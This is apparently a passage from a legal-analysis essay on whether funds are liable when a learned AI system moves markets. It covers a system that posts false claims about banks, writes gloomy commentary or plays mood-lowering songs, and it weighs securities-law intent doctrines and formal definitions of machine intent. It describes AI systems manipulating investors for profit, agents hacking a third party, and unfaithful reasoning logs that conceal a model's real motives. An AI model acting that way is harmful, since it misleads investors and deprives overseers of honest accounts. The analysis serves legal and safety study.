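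Carson Block, who runs the short-selling firm Muddy Waters, objects that Citron had filed no registration statement and owed its readers no special duty. His objection is only partly convincing, because Rule 10b-5 forbids anyone from telling half-truths. The better question for an appeal is whether "I am short" implies anything about how long the speaker will stay short.

In June 2026 the jury convicted Left on 13 of 17 counts. The Standard's *US jury finds investor Andrew Left guilty of securities fraud* quotes him as saying afterwards, "There were no false statements". Bloomberg's *Short Seller Left Seeks Mistrial Over ‘Unusual’ Courtroom Error* (2026) reports that he also sought a mistrial because the jurors had used an outdated verdict form and found him guilty of an offence that was not part of the trial. In late August he was awaiting sentencing on August 31 and planned to appeal. No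 appeals court had yet reviewed the conviction.

### Is accurate but gloomy commentary a half-truth?

Left had described his own trading, and the jury could find those descriptions misleading. The manager in Case B might say nothing about the fund's position. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers statements. The Court compared the difference between silence and a half-truth to that between a child not telling his parents he ate a whole cake and telling them only that he had dessert.

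If the fund calls its commentary independent or impartial, that is probably a half-truth, since the fund's position determines the tone. Writing "we are worried about the market" when nobody at the fund is worried is probably misleading too, because an opinion is false if the speaker doesn't hold it. A manager who publishes only accurate facts under a neutral title is much safer. In *Zweig v. Hearst* (1979), the Ninth Circuit did require a financial columnist to tell readers about shares he owned and planned to sell, but later Supreme Court decisions have made courts more reluctant to impose such duties on people who have no special relationship with investors.

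The choice of facts could also mislead. If the commentary reports that unemployment rose in March and leaves out that it fell by more in April, readers will get a false impression of the economy. But every commentator leaves things out. Facts about the whole economy are also easy to find elsewhere, so an omission about the S&P 500 is less likely to matter than one about an obscure company.

Tone is a poor basis for a fraud case. Under the puffery rule, courts assume that a reasonable investor ignores vague enthusiasm, such as the promise of a "MAJOR MOONSHOT" that a language model generated in Byrd's experiment. The fund in Case B makes money only if real investors respond to tone. A prosecutor could use the fund's profits as evidence that the tone mattered. A defendant would answer that the legal test concerns reasonable investors, who would not sell the S&P 500 because of tone.

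The manager could avoid most of this risk by adding a sentence to each article. After Left's indictment, Muddy Waters changed its notice to say that it intends to begin closing most of its short positions, "possibly all", once a report appears. With a similar notice, little in Case B could be called deceptive. The commentary might still work, however, because readers can feel gloomy even when they know the author is short.

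The First Amendment also protects truthful commentary, though not fraud. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court said that the fear that speech might persuade "provides no lawful basis for quieting it." Courts would probably strike down a law against publishing accurate but depressing news. A requirement to disclose the fund's position would be more likely to survive, because it adds information.

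### The arguments over Case C

The argument for liability in Case C starts with what the manager hides. Listeners think the app chooses songs to please them, but it chooses songs to make them sell. If the app advertises "music chosen for you", that is arguably a lie. The lie could matter to their investment decisions. People may be treating their low mood as a sign that the market looks bad, as in the misattribution account of sunshine, and would perhaps discount the feeling if they knew its source. The manager changes the music only because of the fund's position, so the change would meet the but-for test from *Masri*. The ban on price manipulation in section 6(c)(3) applies to anyone who manipulates a price "directly or indirectly", and does not list forbidden methods.

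The defence would reply that any deception concerns music. In *Chadbourne & Parke v. Troice* (2014), the Supreme Court read "in connection with" in a related securities statute to require that a misrepresentation be material to somebody's decision to buy or sell a security. Almost nobody considers a playlist when deciding whether to sell shares. The people who do sell have accurate information about the companies and really want to sell, so the market receives no false signal about supply or demand. The manager could also delete the advertisement that contains the lie, and the songs would have the same effect.

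The reasoning behind a conviction would also be hard to confine to this case. Shops play cheerful music to increase sales, and film studios release comedies while their owners hold shares. If hoping to lift the market made these acts manipulation, purpose alone would separate a crime from ordinary life. Some courts accept that purpose alone can make a trade manipulative, but trades take place in the market. Extending that rule to songs would surprise most people who publish anything, and courts usually resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

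The First Amendment protects music, and in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court indicated that it also protects many of the choices platforms make about what to show in a feed. The government could argue that it is punishing the trading scheme rather than the song, just as it can punish fraud carried out in words, but that argument is weaker when nothing in the content is false.

The defence has the better argument under section 10(b) and Rule 10b-5, unless the app's provider has made a specific false promise about how the app selects content. The question is more open under section 6(c)(3), because that section does not mention deception and covers attempts, but no reported case seems to have applied it to anything like a playlist. The human manager in Case C would therefore probably win, despite having planned everything and admitted it. Proving that a learning system had the same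 intent would not help a prosecutor if the act is lawful.

The SEC may be able to change this for shares without a new statute. Section 9(i) of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1990, lets it adopt rules "reasonably designed to prevent manipulation of price levels of the equity securities market". That wording fits an attempt to move the whole index much better than the older provisions do, and it covers any "act or practice" connected with buying or selling shares, not just trades and statements. But the section prohibits nothing until the SEC writes a rule, and the SEC would have to explain in that rule what makes changing investors' mood manipulative.

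## Whose state of mind counts when no person chose the strategy?

Courts look for a guilty state of mind in the people who built, run or supervise the system. If none of them suspects what it is doing, the main manipulation offences probably don't apply. The fund risks liability once its staff ignore a serious warning that the system posts false claims, or leave it running after seeing that it profits by changing its content. In Case C even that may not be enough for liability, because the only existing prohibition that might cover the songs requires the strictest kind of intent.

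If a human manager admits to wanting the index to fall, intent is not in dispute. When the learning system takes the manager's place again, no person has chosen the rumours, the gloomy sentences or the songs. Case A is the clearest test of whose intent counts, because its posts are deceptive whoever wrote them. For Cases B and C, this section assumes for now that a court would accept the content as a manipulative act.

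### From purpose to carelessness

For 24 years Leston Nay, the president of a Chicago brokerage, took customers' money for escrow accounts that did not exist. He hid the fraud partly by letting nobody else open his mail. After his death the customers sued the brokerage's auditors, Ernst & Ernst, for negligence, arguing that a proper audit would have uncovered the mail rule and then the fraud. They did not accuse the auditors of dishonesty, and they lost. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that nobody can win damages under section 10(b) without showing scienter, which it defined as "a mental state embracing intent to deceive, manipulate, or defraud". A fund that never checks what its software has learned resembles those auditors, although the fund also keeps the profits from the software's trades.

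Lawyers distinguish several levels of fault. In Case A, where the system posts that a healthy bank has run out of cash, they would look like this:

- Specific intent: someone at the fund wants the post to push the price to an artificial level.
- Knowledge: someone knows that the post is false and that the price will probably fall, whether or not they want it to.
- Recklessness: someone goes ahead despite a danger of misleading investors that they know about, or that is too obvious to have missed.
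- Negligence: nobody realises the danger, but a reasonably careful firm would have.

The Supreme Court left open in 1976 whether recklessness counts as scienter. Every federal appeals court that has decided the question since has accepted some form of recklessness. The state of mind a provision requires matters a great deal in practice. Scopino (2016), in *Do Automated Trading Systems Dream of Manipulating the Price of Futures Contracts?*, points out that many of the CFTC's civil cases depend on proving scienter or specific intent. The main provisions differ in which state of mind they require.

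| Provision | State of mind required |
|---|---|
| Commodity Exchange Act, sections 6(c)(3) and 9(a)(2), on price manipulation | Specific intent to create an artificial price |
| Commodity Exchange Act, ban on spoofing | Intent, when placing an order, to cancel it |
| Securities Exchange Act, section 9(a)(2) | Purpose of inducing others to trade |
| Securities Exchange Act, section 9(a)(4) | The same purpose, and knowledge or reason to believe that the statement is false |
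| Securities Exchange Act, section 10(b), with Rule 10b-5 | Scienter, including recklessness |
| Commodity Exchange Act, section 6(c)(1), with Rule 180.1 | Intent or recklessness |
| Securities Act, section 17(a)(1) | Scienter |
| Securities Act, sections 17(a)(2) and 17(a)(3) | Negligence |

The last row comes from *Aaron v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1980). Two salesmen at a New York brokerage told investors that Lawn-A-Mat, a lawn-care company, would soon start making a small car. The company's lawyer twice telephoned their supervisor, Aaron, to say this was false, and Aaron's own files showed no such plans. Aaron told one salesman to call the lawyer and did nothing else. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the SEC must prove scienter under section 10(b), just as private investors must. But it held that negligence is enough under two parts of section 17(a) of the Securities Act,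 one covering obtaining money through a false or misleading statement and the other covering practices that operate "as a fraud or deceit upon the purchaser". The Court thought the quoted wording concerned the effect on investors more than the culpability of the person responsible.

A negligence rule would be very useful against a learning system, but this one applies only to people who offer or sell securities, and the fund trades index futures. If the fund traded shares instead, the rule could cover a system that posted false good news and then sold to the people who believed it. The rule would fit a short position badly, because the fund would sell first, post false bad news and then buy the shares back, so the people it deceived would be sellers. The rule also requires some deception, which Case C may lack, and most appeals courts let only the government enforce it.

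### Why intent matters

The CFTC has treated intent as essential to price manipulation in futures. In *Indiana Farm Bureau*, it required proof that the accused acted with the purpose of causing an artificial price. Expecting to influence the price was not enough, because anyone who places a large order expects that.

The commission required intent out of fairness to ordinary traders. Suppose a grain company buys heavily because it needs the grain, and the price jumps. Without an intent requirement, a regulator could later find that the company had gained from the jump and call its purchases manipulation. Traders would then have to avoid any large order that might prove profitable.

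This argument is strongest for conduct that is usually innocent, such as buying futures or playing slow songs. It is weaker for false posts, because nobody has a legitimate need to announce that a healthy bank has run out of cash. A rule against careless falsehoods would therefore threaten lawful business much less.

### The designer's purpose

A person who designs software to manipulate a market can be guilty even though the software places every order. Michael Coscia commissioned two trading programs and used them for about ten weeks in 2011 to spoof the market with orders he intended to cancel.

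In *USA v. Michael Coscia*, Judge Ripple (2017) describes one round of trading in copper futures. Coscia's program offered to sell five contracts slightly above the market price. It then placed large buy orders at three rising prices just below that offer, so that demand seemed to be growing. Once another trader had bought the five contracts, the program placed large sell orders so that it could buy five contracts back for less. The cycle took about two-thirds of a second. Repeated tens of thousands of times, it earned Coscia $1.4 million.

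Coscia said that the orders were real and that anyone could have traded against them. His lawyers added that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, so cancelling proves nothing. But the programmer, Jeremiah Park, testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and "pump" the market. Park had written the software to cancel the large orders after a set time, usually milliseconds, or as soon as another trader began to fill them. On the Chicago exchange, other traders filled about 36% of Coscia's small orders and only 0.08% of the large ones. The appeals court upheld the conviction and the three-year sentence, noting that juries may infer intent from the circumstances because direct evidence of a person's mental state is usually hard to obtain.

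If a learning system discovered the same pattern from a reward for profit, the fill rates would look just as suspicious, but there would be no conversation about decoys and no written rule for cancelling large orders. Starkweather and Nelken (2019), in *Artificial Intent*, note that Coscia had given his programmer if-then rules, and that the prosecutor could tell the jury that the software was "programmed to cancel". A neural network contains no such rules, and even its developers may be unable to explain a particular output. Starkweather and Nelken ask who would be responsible if a trading model discovered spoofing against its designers' wishes, but they leave the question open.

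There would still be some evidence of purpose in the case of the hypothetical fund, because a person must have connected the content to the trading reward. This would be unusual for a music app, and a jury would want to know why it was done. The reason might be innocent. For example, a media group that also owns a trading desk could ask one system to maximise the profits of all its businesses without considering how they might affect one another.

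The person on trial must also have had the manipulative purpose. Jitesh Thakkar's company wrote software for Navinder Sarao, a British trader who pleaded guilty to spoofing in 2016. Prosecutors charged Thakkar too, but in 2019 the judge acquitted him of conspiracy. The jury could not agree on the other charges, and prosecutors dropped them. An engineer who builds the fund's system to order could likewise be innocent even if the customer is guilty.

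### Knowing about an effect and profiting from it

A firm may form a plan only after seeing what its trades do, as investors accuse Credit Suisse of doing. The bank sold notes, known by the ticker XIV, that moved in the opposite direction to futures on the VIX, an index of expected volatility. The notes gained value when investors expected a calm market and lost it when they expected turbulence.

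When the market became turbulent, Credit Suisse bought VIX futures to protect itself from losses. According to the investors' complaint, these futures were in short supply, so the bank's purchases drove up their price and the notes fell further than they would have from the turbulence alone. This happened in 2011, 2015 and 2016, and staff reported each episode to the bank's risk committee.

In January 2018 the bank offered another 16.3 million notes and sold at least 4.2 million of them within days. On February 5 the S&P 500 fell 4.1%. Just after the market closed, the bank bought more than 105,000 VIX futures in 15 minutes, about a quarter of the market. The notes lost more than 96% of their previous day's value. The complaint alleges that investors lost $1.8 billion and the bank gained at least $475 million.

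The trial judge dismissed the case because the complaint did not support a strong enough inference of scienter. In *Set Capital LLC v. Credit Suisse Group AG* (2021), the Second Circuit revived the manipulation claim. It reasoned that the bank had seen the effect three times and had responded by reserving the right to make buyers of new notes sell it hedging instruments, which suggested that it understood the danger. The bank had then issued more notes, knowing that it would need to buy even more futures in the next crisis. A jury could infer that the bank had acted knowingly or recklessly and had wanted the notes to collapse. The court also pointed to the bank's misleading statement in the sales documents that it had "no reason to believe" its hedging would have a material effect.

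The ruling is useful against a firm that learns what its system does, but it doesn't prove the allegations against Credit Suisse. At that stage the court had to take the investors' allegations as true, and their explanation only had to be at least as convincing as the innocent one, that the bank was managing its risk. Law360's *Judge Partially Certifies Credit Suisse XIV Notes Class Action* (2025) reports that the manipulation claim can proceed on behalf of a class of investors. Their lawyers filed an amended complaint, Cohen Milstein's *Consol. Third Amended Complaint Set Capital v Credit Suisse* (2026), in March 2026.

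### What a program's owner knows

A Singapore case is more directly about whose knowledge counts when two programs trade with each other. B2C2, a trading firm, used software to quote prices on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. B2C2's programmer, Boonen, had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, for use when the exchange had almost no other orders. In April 2017, a mistake by Quoine left the exchange in that state, and its software bought ether for several customers at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued.

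Quoine argued that B2C2 had knowingly exploited the customers' mistake about the price. But nobody at either company knew about the trades when they happened, so the Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) looked at the state of mind of the programmer, Boonen. It asked whether he had written the software knowing that only a mistaken person would ever accept the fallback price, and meaning to exploit that mistake. The court decided that he had not, and B2C2 won.

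The trial judge had considered only what the programmer knew when writing the software. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading* explains that the appeal court extended the relevant period to the moment of the trade. Someone who learns of a mistake after the software is finished, and leaves the software running to profit from it, has the relevant knowledge. So does someone who deliberately avoids learning the obvious.

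The court's approach infers what a programmer wanted from what the program did. It relied on B2C2's software being deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* also sorts AI systems by whether they are deterministic. But a learned strategy can be deterministic too. Once trained, a network like the one in Byrd's experiment produces the same order and the same tone whenever it receives the same market data, yet no programmer chose the tone. Its behaviour can be traced back only to a reward for making money, which is the aim of nearly every trader.

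If the system keeps learning, timing is a further problem. Suppose the engineers finish their work in January, and in June the system begins to match its songs to its position. In January there was no strategy for anyone to know about. Two critics of the trial judgment had made a similar complaint about ordinary software, saying it was unrealistic to credit a past programmer with knowledge of a future mistake "a la Nostradamus". The court replied that the programmer need only foresee the type of mistake. An engineer might likewise foresee that a system with control over content could learn to exploit its audience, without foreseeing that it would use sad songs. But foreseeing a risk and carrying on is closer to recklessness than to intent.

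The extended period suits a learning system much better. If staff discover in July what the system has been doing and leave it on for the profit, it no longer matters what anybody knew in January. The case concerned contracts and does not bind American judges, but its reasoning here is close to that in *Set Capital*.

### Scattered knowledge and missing employees

A company can have scienter only through its people, and at a large firm there may be no single person who knows enough. An engineer at the fund might know that the system controls the playlist, a trader that the fund is short, and an analyst that profits are higher on days with slow songs. If they never share what they know, nobody at the fund understands the scheme.

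Courts have sometimes treated a company as knowing everything its employees knew between them. In a 1987 case against the Bank of New England, a federal appeals court let a jury do this when deciding whether the bank had knowingly failed to report large cash withdrawals. Courts are more reluctant to piece together an intent to defraud from several employees, and usually look for at least one responsible person who had it. That seems right, since employees can each know a harmless fact without any of them wanting to deceive anyone.

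Investors don't always have to name the guilty person at the start of a case. In *Makor v. Tellabs* (2008), the Seventh Circuit imagined that General Motors had announced sales of a million SUVs when the real number was zero. The court said somebody senior must have known, so investors could allege scienter without identifying that person. The same inference might work in Case A if the fund published a falsehood that glaring under its own name. It would not work in Case C, where an executive could hear the playlist every day without noticing anything wrong.

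Employer liability doesn't solve the problem either. Under the futures statute, a company is liable for what its officials, agents and other people acting for it do within the scope of their work. Nobody has to show that the company's managers were at fault, but somebody must still have committed the offence. If the offence requires intent and no employee had any, the company isn't liable under this rule.

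The Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it, not as an employee. On that view, the fund cannot deny publishing the posts on the ground that its software did it. But a tool does not supply the intent, and whether a learned system could have an intention of its own is a separate question.

### The fund under four states of knowledge

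Suppose first that nobody at the fund suspects anything. This is believable in Case C, because the evidence that songs can move the S&P 500 is so thin that even a careful firm might not think to check. Then nobody has scienter, and a court might not find negligence.

Ignorance is a weaker excuse in Case A. Anyone who deploys a language model in 2026 should know that it can invent facts. If a fund lets one publish unchecked claims about companies and trades on the market's response, a court could find the risk of misleading investors obvious. The fund might therefore be reckless even if nobody there had thought about manipulation.

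Suppose an analyst writes a memo to the managers. If the analyst attaches six false posts about banks, the managers' position is close to Aaron's. He had heard about specific false statements that his salesmen were still making, and the trial judge found that he had intentionally failed to stop them. Managers who read such a memo and do nothing are at least reckless. If the analyst warns only that the system might one day learn to exploit its audience, the memo is much weaker evidence, because it adds little to the Bank of England's public warning. If the managers respond by testing the system and find nothing, the memo may even help their defence.

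This gives managers a reason to discourage memos. American courts limit that tactic through the doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats people as knowing a fact if they believed it was very probably true and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The doctrine covers a manager who cancels a test because the result is likely to be bad, but not one who never thought of running it.

The analysis changes again when staff see profit following the songs and leave the system on. They could quickly notice that the songs match the fund's position. If the two were unrelated, upbeat songs would coincide with long positions and slow songs with short ones on about half of all days, so a match on 70 days out of 100 would be four standard errors above chance. Learning whether the songs affect the market would take years, by the earlier estimate. Staff could therefore know that the system plays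 sad songs when it is short, and that it makes money, without knowing that the songs are the reason. The system might just be good at predicting when the index will fall.

In Case A this uncertainty makes little difference. Staff who know that the posts are false, and keep publishing them because the fund profits, intend to deceive investors even if they don't know how much of the profit comes from the lies. In Case B the staff's knowledge matters only if the commentary is misleading, so a fund that publishes accurate information and discloses its position faces much less legal risk.

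In Case C a prosecutor would have to argue, as the investors did in *Set Capital*, that knowledge and profit show a purpose. Leaving a system alone is weaker evidence of purpose than issuing millions of extra notes. The case would be stronger if the fund doubled its position after noticing the pattern, or bought a second app. It would be stronger still if the sad songs were driving listeners away and the fund kept playing them, because the trading profit would then be the only obvious reason to do so. Staff could reply, as the aluminium warehouse operators did, that they had not aimed at the effect, and a jury would have to decide whether to believe them.

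Finally, suppose emails show that the fund connected the playlist to its trading system in the hope of moving the index. The fund would then have intent even though software chose the songs, just as Coscia had intent even though he did not choose each of his orders. Against a charge of attempted manipulation, the defence would have to argue that changing people's mood is not a manipulative act.

Liability for false posts could therefore begin before anyone at the fund notices a pattern, if the danger was obvious enough. It becomes likely once managers ignore a specific warning. It is hard to see how liability for the songs could begin before staff recognise what the system is doing and decide to keep the profits.

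### Is there a liability gap?

Several legal scholars argue that learning systems leave a gap in the law. Yesha Yadav wrote in 2016 that programmers cannot foresee everything their trading algorithms will do, which undermines tests based on intent. She thought that negligence and strict liability, which requires no fault, also fit automated markets badly, because small errors are routine and can spread quickly. In 2018 Yavar Bathaee argued that intent tests fail when nobody can explain why an AI system acted as it did. He proposed a sliding scale, with the test depending on how transparent the system is and how closely people supervise it.

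Joseph Hall, a securities lawyer at Davis Polk, has written about this problem with AI agents, which can pursue a goal for long periods without instructions at each step. According to Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026), Hall thinks such agents conflict with a legal system that depends on "pinpointing who decided what, and why". In another article in the series, quoted by Davis Polk, he describes manipulation law as "built around an actor whose intent is to mislead the market". In *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, Hall discusses an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked a third party without human instruction, and asks whether anything could replace scienter if no person were behind a financial crime.

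But courts rarely have direct evidence of intent even when a human places every order, and they have long inferred it from conduct. Recklessness covers people who ignore an obvious danger. Firms also study where their profits come from, so a fund making $25 million a year from its content would probably find out that the content was the source. And a firm that chooses software because it learns should expect it to learn. According to Scopino, a Citigroup executive described the bank's trading system, Dagger, as "self-learning" in a 2010 magazine article.

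The reply is convincing for Case A, where recklessness is enough and false posts are easy to find. It is less convincing for Case C, because the provisions that accept recklessness also require deception, and the ban on price manipulation requires a purpose to create an artificial price. A prosecutor who can show only that the fund was reckless about its playlist therefore has no suitable charge. The fund may also never learn where its profit comes from.

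This gap is not necessarily a fault in the law, since an intent requirement is meant to spare people who move a price by accident. The strongest objection to the requirement is that it gives managers a reason not to ask how a system makes its profit. A manager who tells staff to lower investors' mood for profit creates evidence of intent, but one who rewards a system for profit, gives it a music app and asks no questions may get the same result without creating any. For such cases, Scopino turns to the claim that the firm failed to supervise the people who set up and monitor its trading systems. The CFTC can bring that claim without proving that anyone meant to manipulate a price.

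## Can a learned system itself intend to move a price?

A learning system can meet some workable definitions of intention, including ones that a court could test by experiment. But the definitions give conflicting answers in simple cases, and a test can give the wrong answer for a system that has finished training. Even a clear finding that the software intended to move a price would not by itself make anyone liable under current US law.

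The ban on price manipulation requires a purpose to create an artificial price, and perhaps nobody at the fund had one. A prosecutor might point to the system's purpose instead. Courts already infer people's intentions from their conduct. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, quotes an English judge who told jurors that they could not look inside a man's head, so they had to go by what he did and said. A court might infer software's purpose from its conduct in the same way, without deciding whether software has a mind.

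### Would it still play the cheerful songs?

Suppose the app earns money from its listeners, the fund has a long position in index futures, and the reward counts all the profit. The songs then affect profit by two routes:

content → mood → price → profit

content → listener income → profit

Each arrow means that a change in the first thing causes a change in the second. A cheerful playlist earns $10,000 a day from listeners and another $3,000 by raising the index, for a total of $13,000. A neutral playlist earns $11,000 a day from listeners and nothing through prices, so the system plays the cheerful one.

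Suppose the index would rise anyway, so that the fund gets the 3 whatever the app plays. The neutral playlist would then earn 14, and the cheerful one would still earn 13. A system that maximises profit would switch to the neutral playlist, so the price rise was its reason for playing the cheerful one.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, turn this reasoning into a definition. An agent intended to cause an outcome o with action a if guaranteeing that another action a′ also caused o would make a′ at least as good for the agent. In symbols, with U for the agent's reward:

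U(a) ≤ U(a′, with o guaranteed)

In the example, 13 ≤ 14.

A system can also intend the steps it takes toward its goal. If listeners were going to be cheerful anyway, the index would rise without the cheerful songs, and the neutral playlist would again win by 14 to 13. The system therefore also intended to cheer people up. Similarly, in an example from Ward and colleagues, a coffee-fetching robot intends to get the beans because it would skip that step if it already had them. On this definition, the fund could not argue that its system sought only profit, because the system made the profit by raising the price.

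The definition also resembles the but-for test from *SEC v. Masri*, under which a court considers whether a trader would have made the same trade without wishing to affect the price. Without the price effect, the neutral playlist scores higher, 11 to 10.

### When the system has two reasons

If the cheerful playlist instead earns 12 from listeners, its total is 15. The neutral playlist earns 14 if the index is going to rise anyway, so the system still plays the cheerful one. By the definition above, the price rise is a side effect. Ward and colleagues compare such side effects to a neighbour's car that burns when a man sets fire to his own garage for the insurance money.

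However, people often act for several reasons at once, so Ward and colleagues give a fuller definition. Under it, the intended outcomes are the smallest set that would remove the chosen action's advantage if they were all already guaranteed.

| Guaranteed outcome | Cheerful playlist | Neutral playlist | Better choice |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| None | 15 | 11 | Cheerful |
| Price rise | 15 | 14 | Cheerful |
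| Listener income of 12 | 15 | 12 | Cheerful |
| Both | 15 | 15 | Tie |

Only the two outcomes together remove the advantage, so the system intended both. The general condition is

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π̂, with Y as it would be under π]

where π is the policy the system follows, π̂ is an alternative policy, Y is the set of outcomes, and E is an average over whatever the system is uncertain about. No smaller set may satisfy the condition.

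Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, had already used a similar condition. They describe a man who plants a bomb because he wants two people dead. He would still plant it if either one were going to die anyway, yet he plainly intends both deaths. Their account differs in a second step, which picks out the best result the agent thought possible. If the index might rise by three basis points or, on a rare day, by 50, the system would intend only the rise of 50. Ward and colleagues avoid this by counting any outcome that gave the agent a reason to act, provided the agent could influence it.

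The fuller definition works well for the bomber but is too broad for market manipulation. Under it, the system would have intended the price rise even if the cheerful playlist earned 12 from listeners and only one cent through the index. The honest grain buyer whom the CFTC's intent requirement protects would also have intended a price rise if it brought a profit on grain already in store. A court would do better with the simpler definition, although it would excuse a system that had two reasons, each sufficient on its own.

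Ashton starts from criminal law instead. An agent directly intends a result x by doing a if it had other options, could observe or infer the result, could foresee that a might cause it, and aimed at it. A court may infer the aim from the choice if, for some available alternative a′,

P(x | a′) < P(x | a)

where P is the agent's own estimate of the probability. The neutral playlist is less likely to raise the index, so a system that foresaw the effect intended the price rise in both examples. It would also have intended the rise if the fund were short and lost money from it. Ashton defends the inference as what courts already do when, say, someone fires a loaded gun at another person's head. But few people have an innocent reason to do that, and there are many innocent reasons to play cheerful music.

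Ashton also defines oblique intent, which covers side effects that the agent considers almost certain. The standard example is the death of the passengers when someone bombs a plane to collect the insurance. A companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), adds oblique intent to definitions like Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's. Oblique intent would not help much with a charge of price manipulation, because the CFTC has said that expecting to influence a price is not enough.

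Expert witnesses could also reach opposite conclusions by drawing the causal diagram differently. In the second example, suppose that the extra listener income comes from mood too, because cheerful people stay in the app longer. One expert attaches this money directly to mood instead of listing listener income separately. Guaranteeing a cheerful mood then brings the neutral playlist up to 15 by itself, so the system intended the mood but not the price rise. A second expert lists listener income separately, and by the fuller definition the system did intend the price rise. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner found the same problem with a student who studies to get good grades and, through them, a job. They accept that intention depends on the choice of model.

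The result also depends on which alternative the court compares with the cheerful playlist. If the app played nothing, it would earn nothing from listeners, so with the price rise guaranteed, silence would earn 3 and the cheerful playlist 13. A defendant who persuaded the court to compare the playlist only with silence would therefore win even in the first example under the simpler definition.

### Testing a system that has finished training

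To run such a test, experts would need a copy of the system as it was at the time and a simulated market in which they could guarantee a price rise. They might not need to know what the system was trying to achieve. In Ward and colleagues' behavioural version, a system intends an outcome if it changes its policy when someone guarantees that outcome:

Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M, with Y guaranteed)

Here M is a model of the system's environment, Γ(M) is the policy the system adopts there, and Y is again the smallest set that makes a difference. This version matches the earlier one only if the system responds optimally to every such change and the experts' model of the market matches the system's own.

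Reading the software may not show whether it intends to move a price. A Q-learning system might store only the numbers 13 for the cheerful playlist and 11 for the neutral one, without separating listener income from trading profit. Ashton's definition of intent requires the agent to foresee the result. Ashton acknowledges that such a system may not explicitly predict any results, but thinks it plans implicitly because its estimates reflect how desirable later states are.

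Experiments with the video game CoinRun illustrate a problem with the behavioural test. Researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and ran to the end. Ward and colleagues conclude that it had not intended to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, changed course to collect them, so it had intended to get them.

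The playlist system could behave like the first agent. If its songs moved the index throughout training, it never had to learn what to do when the index would rise anyway, and its inputs might not include that information. It would keep playing cheerful songs during the test and so appear innocent, although it had learned to play them because they raised the price. Experts could instead train a fresh copy with the price rise guaranteed. If the copy learned to play neutral songs, the cheerful ones must have been rewarded in the original training because they raised the price. But that would be a finding about the training, and a court might not accept that it shows the intention of the system the fund used.

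A system can also pass the test without anything like a plan. A crude program that keeps trying both playlists and favours whichever has earned more would eventually switch to the neutral one if the price would rise anyway. Ward and colleagues concede that their behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems, and think it fits better the more closely a system resembles a rational agent. Ashton would at least exclude the random experiments at the start of training, since a system that is still finding out what its actions do can hardly intend their results. But there is no obvious point at which a system stops experimenting and starts acting on purpose.

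Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose scoring a system's intentionality instead of applying a yes-or-no test. Evaluators would rate the system from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence, and average the five ratings. Nobody has validated the score yet. A high score also would not show that a system intended to move a price, since a system could pursue its goals in a highly organised way without trying to do so.

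Language models are easier to question, but their intentions are harder to test, because a prompt meant to guarantee one outcome can also affect the model's behavior in other ways. In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. The added sentence may instead have helped it identify what the text was, or made it more cautious. Telling a trading agent that the index will rise anyway could similarly change its behavior by raising the subject of market manipulation.

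### When the agent writes down its reasons

Agents built on language models often write out their reasoning before they act. Suppose the fund's log for one morning contains the sentence "We are long, and upbeat songs should lift the index, so play them." A prosecutor would treat this much like Coscia's instructions about decoys. But Coscia's programmer wrote the software from his instructions, whereas the agent's sentence might not have influenced its choice of songs.

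Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this as a causal path from the prompt, through the reasoning, to the answer. When reasoning is unfaithful, the prompt can also affect the answer directly, without passing through the written reasoning.

One common experiment adds a hint to a question and checks whether the model's output mentions using it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output did so about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. In another study they cite, the figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 59%. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may differ. They also mention a warning that hint experiments can overstate how common unfaithful reasoning is, but *Lie to Me* (2026) cites evidence that it is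 frequent in ordinary use too.

The omissions can be hard to spot. Barez and colleagues describe a model that received a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. It wrote out a calculation that arrived at 4, but an analysis of its internal workings showed that it had started from the hint and invented steps to fit. An agent might likewise choose songs for their effect on the index and then write about tempo and variety. The absence of prices from its log is therefore weak evidence that they did not influence its choices.

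A log that does mention prices is better evidence, but the model may have chosen the songs first and come up with the reason afterwards. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research in which models kept reasoning long after they had settled on an answer, but notes that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) links the causal role of written reasoning to the difficulty of the task. Choosing between two playlists is easy, so a model could do it without relying on anything it wrote. It would be much harder to build up a position over a week, change the songs and sell before the mood faded. If an agent wrote out that plan and then followed it, it probably relied on what it wrote.

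Experts can check a stated reason by changing the factor it cites. *Position* (2026) describes a method that alters the factor a model named as decisive, then compares the model's behaviour with what its reasoning implied. In the fund's case, experts could rerun the same morning many times with no position in index futures. If the agent still chose upbeat songs just as often, its stated reason was probably not the real one.

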